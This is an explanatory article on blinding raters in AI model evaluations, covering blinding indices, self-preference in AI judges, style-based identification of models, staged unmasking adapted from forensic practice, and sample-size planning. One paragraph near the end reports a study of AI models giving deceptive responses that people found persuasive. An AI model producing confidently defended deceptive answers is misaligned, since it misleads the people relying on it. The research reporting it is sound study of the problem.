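An organiser can ask raters which model they think wrote the response and offer "don't know" as an answer. Suppose there are two possible models and 100 raters, of whom 50 guess correctly, 20 guess wrongly and 30 don't know. Researchers who run drug trials use an index of this kind to check whether patients have worked out which treatment they received:

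blinding index = (correct − incorrect) / all = (50 − 20) / 100 = 0.30

An index of 1 means everyone identified the model, and −1 means everyone named the wrong one. With two equally likely candidates, guessing at random gives an index of about 0. If each of the 100 raters guesses once, the 95% range around 0.30 is roughly 0.15 to 0.45, so the result is unlikely to be luck.

When two models are compared, the index also gives a rough estimate of how much bias remains with the names hidden. In the earlier example of two equally good models, showing the names raised the famous one's win rate from 50% to 55%. Suppose that raters who guess are influenced as much as if they had seen the names. The 50 correct raters then choose the famous model 55% of the time, the 20 wrong ones 45% of the time and the other 30 half the time. Its overall win rate is 51.5%. This rise of 1.5 percentage points is 30%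 of the full effect, or about 10 rating points instead of 35.

An index of 0 doesn't prove that raters had no opinion about the source. If 50 raters guessed correctly and 50 guessed incorrectly, the index would be 0 even though every rater had a name in mind. Their biases would cancel in this comparison, but they might not in a study with more models. The organiser should report which names raters guessed as well as how many guesses were correct.

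The index also needs to be calculated separately for each model. Suppose raters can't tell the models apart but guess "ChatGPT" 60% of the time and "Claude" 40%. They would be right on 60% of ChatGPT's responses, giving an index of +0.20, and on 40% of Claude's, giving −0.20. The average is correctly 0, but someone who looked only at ChatGPT's responses would conclude that raters had recognised it.

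With more than two candidates, random guessing is wrong more often than right, so the index at chance falls below 0. If there are k equally likely candidates and everyone guesses, it is:

1/k − (k − 1)/k = 2/k − 1

For five candidates, that is −0.60. If 30% of raters answer "don't know", the other 70% bring it to 0.7 × −0.60 = −0.42. An index of 0.30 would therefore be much stronger evidence of a leak with five candidates than with two. A corrected version sets chance back to 0 for any number of candidates:

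corrected index = (correct − incorrect / (k − 1)) / all

With five candidates, the same 50 correct and 20 wrong guesses give an index of 0.45. For the AI model that chose a paper's author correctly 42% of the time, the correction raises the index from about −0.15, which looks like failure, to 0.28. For the people who were right 11% of the time, the corrected index is −0.11.

Raters should guess which model wrote a response only after they have finished rating. Asking first draws their attention to the model's identity and may lead them to choose a score that fits their guess. Asking after every response has a similar effect, because raters will start looking for clues in the next one. They also shouldn't learn whether they guessed correctly until the study is over.

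Late guesses have a weakness too, because raters may base them on the score they have just given. Suppose model A is better and wins 70% of its comparisons with model B. If raters recognise neither model but assume that the response they preferred came from A, 70% of their guesses will be right and the index will be 0.40.

One check is to look at the raters who preferred B's response. If raters simply assume that the response they prefer is A's, all of these raters will guess wrong. If most of them identify A correctly, something other than their preference must have revealed it. Asking raters to explain their guesses also helps, since "it put spaces around its dashes" suggests recognition and "it was the better answer" doesn't. Even so, a link between guesses and votes can't show which came first. Some raters may have voted for A because they recognised it, while others may have guessed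 A because they had voted for it.

### Preferences that remain when names are hidden

Blinding can remove a bias towards a model's name, but it doesn't remove a preference for features that one model uses more than another. Suppose a rater doesn't know which model wrote either response but always prefers the one with bullet points. Their votes will favour models that use bullet points more often, even though reputation plays no part.

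Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured something similar in AI judges. Eight models answered 620 clinical questions from American doctors, then ranked all the answers to each question. The judges saw no names and were told not to work out which model had written each answer.

The researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it. If the others ranked it fourth on average and the model ranked it second, the self-preference is two places. Because both ranks are for the same answer, this measure doesn't mistake writing better answers for self-preference. Across all questions, the average self-preference was 1.22 places out of a possible seven.

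For 200 of the questions, the judges also ranked the answers with the models' names showing. The table gives the self-preference of four judges and the average for all eight:

| Judge | Names hidden | Names shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.98 | 2.90 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| All eight judges | 1.24 | 1.15 |

Showing the names reduced self-preference by 0.094 places, or about 8% of its blinded size (95% range: 0.040 to 0.148 places), so hiding them did not reduce it. Ansari and colleagues suggest that the judges respond to features such as style, formatting or ways of reasoning. A model could rate answers higher for sharing these features with its own work without recognising which answers it wrote.

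Shared opinions about medicine could produce the same result. A model that favors a certain drug as the first treatment will recommend it in its own answers and give higher ratings to other answers that recommend it. The study can't separate the preference for style from the preference for content, and the researchers have not yet compared the rankings with doctors' judgements.

The 8% figure also doesn't capture any effect that names had on all judges equally. If seeing Claude's name made every judge, including Claude, move Claude's answers up one place, Claude would rise in the overall ranking. Its self-preference would stay the same, because the rank it gave itself and the average rank the others gave it would have moved together. In the earlier blog-post experiment, true labels had a much larger effect on how often Gemini chose its own work, so the small change here may not hold even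 for other tasks with AI judges.

There is even less reason to expect the same figure from people. A human rater has written neither response, so there is no self-preference to measure. People may also be loyal to a company, and if they can't recognise its style, the name gives them new information, so hiding it could remove a much larger share of their bias. The closest human parallel might be someone who has come to prefer one chatbot's layout after years of use, but the medical study did not test that.

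### Can a study remove the effect of style?

Length is one of the easier features to measure. In the medical study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after the researchers controlled for which model wrote it. Longer answers may also contain more useful detail, so this doesn't prove that judges reward padding.

According to Min and colleagues, Arena uses statistical adjustments for length and style. These adjustments, like the site's correction for left-hand position, work only for features that vary separately from the model, as length does from one prompt to the next. They may also take away credit a model deserves, for instance when the longer response is better because it answers the whole question.

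Another option is to change the responses before raters see them. Sun, Yin and colleagues tested how well this hides a model's identity by altering responses from the five chatbots and training a program on each altered version:

| What the program saw | Chatbots named correctly |
|---|---|
| Original responses | 97% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation or layout | 89% |
| A paraphrase by another AI model | 91% |
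| A translation into Chinese | 92% |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58% |

Random guessing would have scored 20%, so even the summaries helped a good deal in identifying the model. Both the content and the style of a model's output seem to identify it. In a separate test with four other models, asking for plain text lowered the program's accuracy only from 96% to 91%, and asking for at most 100 words lowered it to 93%.

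A person might find these altered responses much harder to identify. The program learned from about 10,000 responses per model and was retrained on each kind of alteration, whereas a rater who knows Claude by its layout may not recognise it without that layout. Plain text could therefore blind most people even though a program can still identify the model, and an organiser could use the blinding index to check.

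The alterations that best hide which model produced an output also change what raters are judging. Naseh and colleagues disguised images with small changes. The lightest version reduced correct identification of the model from 90% to 75%, and the heaviest reduced it to 46% but left more visible marks. With text, a summary may leave out a mistake the rater should have caught, and a paraphrase replaces the model's wording with another model's. Even converting a response to plain text is a problem if the user asked for a table, because a rater who sees the figures run together in a paragraph can't judge the table.

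## When should raters be told, and how can a study check the effect?

Converting responses to plain text can hide which model wrote them, but it also spoils any table the user asked for. What to hide from raters, and for how long, depends on what the ratings are for.

### Match the procedure to the purpose

| Purpose | Model's name | Other raters' views | Score to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank models or collect preferences for training | Hide | Hide | First |
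| Measure satisfaction with a named product | Show from the start | Hide | First |
| Settle a disagreement between raters | Hide | Show reasons after the first judgement | Revised, with the first kept |

When ratings are used to rank models or as training data, the organiser wants each rater to add new evidence about the responses. Showing raters a model's name lets its reputation influence their scores, and showing them the majority rating makes their errors more alike.

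A company that surveys its customers wants to know how they experience the product. Customers use it under its own name and after seeing its advertising, so a survey that hid the name would measure an experience no customer has. But a survey that reveals the name can't easily show whether a new model is better than the old one. If satisfaction rises after a launch, the model may have improved, or the publicity may have made people rate it more generously.

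Morabito and colleagues apply their advice to hide a model's identity or measure expectations to satisfaction surveys and ratings inside products too. They suggest a short questionnaire alongside the rating. An analyst could then fit this equation:

rating = a + b × model + c × expectation

"Model" is 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, so b estimates the difference between them among customers who had the same expectations. Customers should answer the questionnaire before they use the product, because a good or bad experience may change what they remember expecting. The adjustment works badly if nearly everyone with the new model expected more than nearly everyone with the old one, because few customers in the two groups then have similar expectations. A company can avoid this problem by giving a random half of its customers the new model without announcing it.

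When raters disagree, reasons are more useful than scores. Suppose Priya gives an answer to the tenant a 3 because it doesn't explain what to do if the landlord refuses to pay, and another rater, Tom, gives it a 6. If Priya sees only Tom's score, she can only follow it or ignore it, but if she also sees his comment that the missing step is in the last paragraph, she can check.

### Hide the source but keep the context

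Raters often need information besides the response. Suppose the company that runs the tenant's chatbot has instructed it: "You are Claude. Answer in under 100 words and do not give legal advice." If Priya doesn't see these instructions, she may mark the answer down for being short and not stating the law. The organiser can show her the instructions with "the assistant" in place of "Claude".

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tested AI models on tasks from real jobs. Experts in each occupation received the original request and its reference files, then ranked two or more pieces of finished work without being told who or what had produced each one.

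Reference facts, such as the legal deadline for returning a deposit, help Priya check an answer whichever model wrote it. A complete reference answer is riskier because she may mark down a good response that takes a different approach. If one of the competing models wrote the reference answer, responses in that model's style will also have an advantage. The organiser can ask her to list the errors she finds before she sees the reference answer.

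### A staged procedure

If raters are to learn a model's name or other people's views at some point, the organiser can collect their judgements in stages:

1. The rater reads the request, its context and the response, and gives a score.
2. The rater states how confident they are in it.
3. The software locks the score and the confidence.
4. The software reveals the model's name, the majority rating or other raters' reasons.
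5. The rater may enter a second score and confidence, with a reason for any change. The software stores these separately.
6. The organiser publishes the results and states which score each one uses.

Suppose Priya scores an answer 4 and says she is 60% sure that most blind raters would be within a point of her. She then sees that the majority gave it a 6, and changes her score to 5 and her confidence to 80%. The organiser can check her reason if she says she had overlooked a deadline in the second paragraph. But if she changed her score because most people gave the answer a 6, her new score adds no evidence about the answer.

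A ranking should use Priya's 4 even if she had made a mistake. If raters corrected only the mistakes that a reveal exposed, the ranking would favour responses with high majority ratings, because raters who had been too harsh would look again while those who had been too generous would not. Instead, the organiser can ask another blind rater to score the answer.

Before seeing the results, the organiser should also choose which score to publish. If model A led model B by 5.1 to 5.0 on first scores but trailed by 5.2 to 5.3 on revised ones, its maker would be tempted to report the first scores.

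### The forensic version

Forensic examiners use a similar sequence. A fingerprint examiner compares a mark from a crime scene, which may be smudged, with a clear print from a known person. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* warns that examiners tend to work backwards from the clear print and may "confirm" features that the mark doesn't contain. In the workflow it describes, examiners finish analysing the mark before they see the known person's print.

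Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, set out a procedure of this kind called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner analyses the crime-scene evidence and documents the result and their confidence in it before seeing the reference material. An older version let examiners make any number of changes afterwards if they documented them. Dror and colleagues object that documentation makes a biased change visible without preventing it, so they propose limits. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add to their first analysis but not delete from it. It could also require another examiner's blind review before anyone changes a high-confidence judgement, or forbid such changes.

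They also suggest that, in cases with many low-confidence judgements, several examiners analyse the evidence independently and then agree on a result before seeing the reference material. Raters could settle disagreements about a response in the same way, without learning which model wrote it.

An examiner has to see a person's print to match a mark to that person, so the method can only delay showing the print. The comparison with rating is limited because a rater never needs a model's name to judge a response for a ranking, and the organiser can leave the name out altogether.

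Dror and Kukucka (2021), in *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, extended the method to expert decisions in general. Experts start with the evidence itself, then see other relevant information in an order based on how biasing, objective and relevant it is. The method can be hard to apply. Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, asked 52 legal psychologists how they would review a child's police interview and a suspect's statement. The researchers thought the method implied watching the video of the interview first, then reading its transcript, then the suspect's statement. Only 16 chose that order. Another 19 put the transcript before the video, and some respondents worried that the child's visible emotions could bias them.

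### How well has anyone tested it?

*Biased and Biasing* reports that the FBI Laboratory put more emphasis on working from the evidence to the suspect after it wrongly identified a man named Mayfield. This shows that the method was influential, but not how it affected errors.

Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Bias is persistent*, tested the order of information with 308 people, most of whom had no experience of assessing criminals. Participants read about a fictional sex offender and filled in a standard scale that predicts reoffending from facts such as age and criminal record. The researchers then told everyone the correct result, a below-average risk. Finally, participants said whether their own assessment would be higher, lower or the same.

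Two of the three groups also read details that the scale doesn't use, such as the man's lack of empathy for his victim. One read them before filling in the scale and the other afterwards.

| Extra details | People | Filled in the scale correctly | Final assessment differed from the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 106 | 81% | 48% |
| Before the scale | 99 | 68% | 76% |
| After the scale | 103 | 77% | 72% |

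Almost all the differences in the last column were towards higher risk. Delaying the details hardly protected the final assessment, which people gave after reading them, but it may have protected the scale, which they had already filled in. Of the people who hadn't yet seen the details, 79% filled in the scale correctly, compared with 68% of those who had. The 95% range for that gap runs from just above zero to about 22 points, and the experiment wasn't designed to make this comparison. The group that saw the details first also had more to read.

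The result is a reason for rating studies to lock the first score and to treat any score revised after the rater learns the model's name as unblinded, even if the rater learned it late.

In *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (2025), Oberlader and Verschuere respond to Kukucka and Quigley-McBride, who objected that the full method would exclude irrelevant details instead of delaying them, and that real assessors don't learn the correct score. Oberlader and Verschuere reply that psychologists who assess offenders have little guidance on which information to use, so irrelevant details often enter their judgements. They agree that researchers still need to test experts and other parts of the method, such as documenting changes.

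### Wait until the batch is finished

Arena reveals the models' names immediately after each vote, so users can see which model they preferred. This may help keep volunteers interested, but paid raters can learn the names later.

Showing a rater the model's name or the majority rating for one response can affect how she judges later ones. If Priya rates 40 responses and sees this information after each one, only her first score is certain to be free of that influence. Waiting until she has rated all 40 keeps every score free of it.

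Waiting makes it harder for Priya to revise her scores, because she may have forgotten the first response by the time she finishes the fortieth. If the organiser wants revised scores, the software should show her each response again next to her original score. If she will return for another batch, the organiser should hold back every reveal until after the last batch, or recruit new raters.

### Measure the effect with random assignment

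An organiser who wants to know whether names affect a study's ratings can reveal them to some raters and not to others. A basic experiment uses the same pairs of responses in three conditions:

| Condition | What the rater does |
|---|---|
| Blind | Votes, then may change the vote without new information |
| Early reveal | Sees the names, then reads and votes |
| Late reveal | Votes, sees the names, then may change the vote |

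The effect of showing names from the start is the difference between the early-reveal votes and the first blind votes. To find the effect of a late reveal, the organiser takes the change between first and second votes in the late-reveal condition and subtracts the same change in the blind condition, because some people change their minds on any second look. The organiser can compare the final votes in the early and late conditions to see whether timing mattered.

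The first votes in the late condition are also blind, so they should match those in the blind condition apart from chance. If they don't, raters may have behaved differently because they expected to learn the names later. Testing the reversal from persuasion research would require a fourth condition, in which raters learn the names after reading but before voting.

The organiser can decide at random whether to show model names, either separately for each rating or once for each rater. Randomising by rating lets the organiser compare the same person's votes with and without names, but the names a rater sees could affect their later blind votes. Randomising by rater avoids this but needs more people. Either way, only first votes made without names should count towards the ranking.

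### How many votes does it take?

The number of votes needed in each condition depends on the size of the change the organiser wants to detect. If p₁ is the win rate without names and p₂ is the win rate with them, the usual formula is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, which limits false alarms to one in 20 when names have no effect. The 0.84 comes from wanting 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size. For a change from 50% to 55%:

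n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

Smaller changes need many more votes:

| Change in win rate | Change in rating | Independent votes per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 70 points | 380 |
| 50% to 55% | 35 points | 1,560 |
| 50% to 52.5% | 17 points | 6,260 |

The effect of when names are revealed is harder to detect than the effect of revealing them at all. If an early reveal raises the win rate to 55% and a late one to 52.5%, a study needs about 6,200 votes in each condition to tell the two apart. The organiser should choose the main comparison in advance, because testing several raises the chance of a false positive.

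These figures assume that every vote is independent. Votes from one person are not, because someone who likes a company will tend to favour its model each time. If each rater casts m votes and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the organiser must multiply the number of votes by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With a correlation of 0.05, detecting a change from 50% to 55% would take:

| Votes per rater | Votes per condition | Raters per condition |
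|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,560 | 1,560 |
| 20 | 3,040 | 152 |
| 100 | 9,280 | 93 |

The study needs at least 78 raters per condition (1,560 × 0.05), no matter how many votes each person casts. It also needs many different prompts, because a name may help one response and hurt another.

The effect of names can cancel out in an average if some raters favour a company and others dislike it. The organiser could survey raters about these preferences before the study and analyse the groups separately, but each group would then need a full-sized sample.

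A pilot study can help estimate the correlation and the likely effect, but a small one can mislead. Morabito and colleagues aimed for 80% power at the 5% significance level and acknowledge that the estimates from their 18-person pilot were noisy.

### What do recent evaluations disclose?

*GDPval* describes what its blinding involved. The experts saw the request and reference files, the work carried no labels, and the experts had to justify their rankings. Two experts agreed 71% of the time. An unlabelled document can still reveal its author through its style, so readers also need to know how often the experts could identify the author.

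The raters in *sudo L7* (2026), a test of coding agents, worked less independently. Software engineers judged whether the agents' work met individual criteria, and on five of the 14 tasks a second engineer repeated the labelling without seeing the first one's labels. But where the AI graders were unanimous, both engineers saw that verdict before confirming or overturning it. The two engineers agreed on 85% of the criteria, and each AI grader agreed with the first engineer on 85% or 86%. These figures may all be too high, because seeing the AI verdicts could have swayed both engineers towards them. The paper reports what the engineers saw, and readers could not spot this problem otherwise.

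"Blinded" can also mean that raters weren't given some information other than the model's name. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) studied deceptive responses from AI models that also rated how firmly they could defend each one. In what the paper calls a "blinded paired evaluation", people said they would be more likely to follow the more firmly defended response in 78% of comparisons. The most important information to hide in this study would be the models' ratings of their own responses. If a report describes raters only as "blinded", readers can't tell what information was hidden from them.

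A report can explain what raters knew, and when, in a few sentences. With invented figures, it might read: "Raters saw the user's request, the system instructions and a fact sheet, but no model names. The software locked each score before revealing anything else, and the ranking uses these first scores. At the end, 38% of raters picked the right model from five, 41% picked a wrong one and 21% didn't know." Readers could use these percentages to calculate a corrected blinding index of about 0.28, which would mean that some raters probably recognised the model.

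### What does blinding cost?

Hiding names takes little time when software displays the responses. Removing clues about authorship from long documents takes longer, as does asking raters for their confidence or a second score. Testing the effect of names can take a great deal of expert time if each judgement is slow. Comparisons in *GDPval* took experts over an hour on average. At an hour per comparison, three conditions with 1,560 comparisons each would take 4,680 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. A laboratory could run the test on shorter tasks instead, but the results may not apply to longer ones, because an expert who studies a document for an hour may rely on its author's name less than someone who skims a paragraph.

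Blinding can also hide information that raters need to judge an answer. If an answer says "click the menu at the top left", a rater who doesn't know which product the user has can't tell whether the advice is right. The organiser may then have to either reveal the product and report that those ratings were not blind, or leave out such prompts and accept a narrower test.

A study can also mislead readers by claiming that ratings were blind without checking whether the blinding worked. In the earlier example with a blinding index of 0.30, about 30% of the bias remained even though the names were hidden. Someone who read only that the ratings were blind might rule out reputation as a reason for the famous model's lead. Asking raters at the end which model they thought they had judged would take each rater less than a minute.
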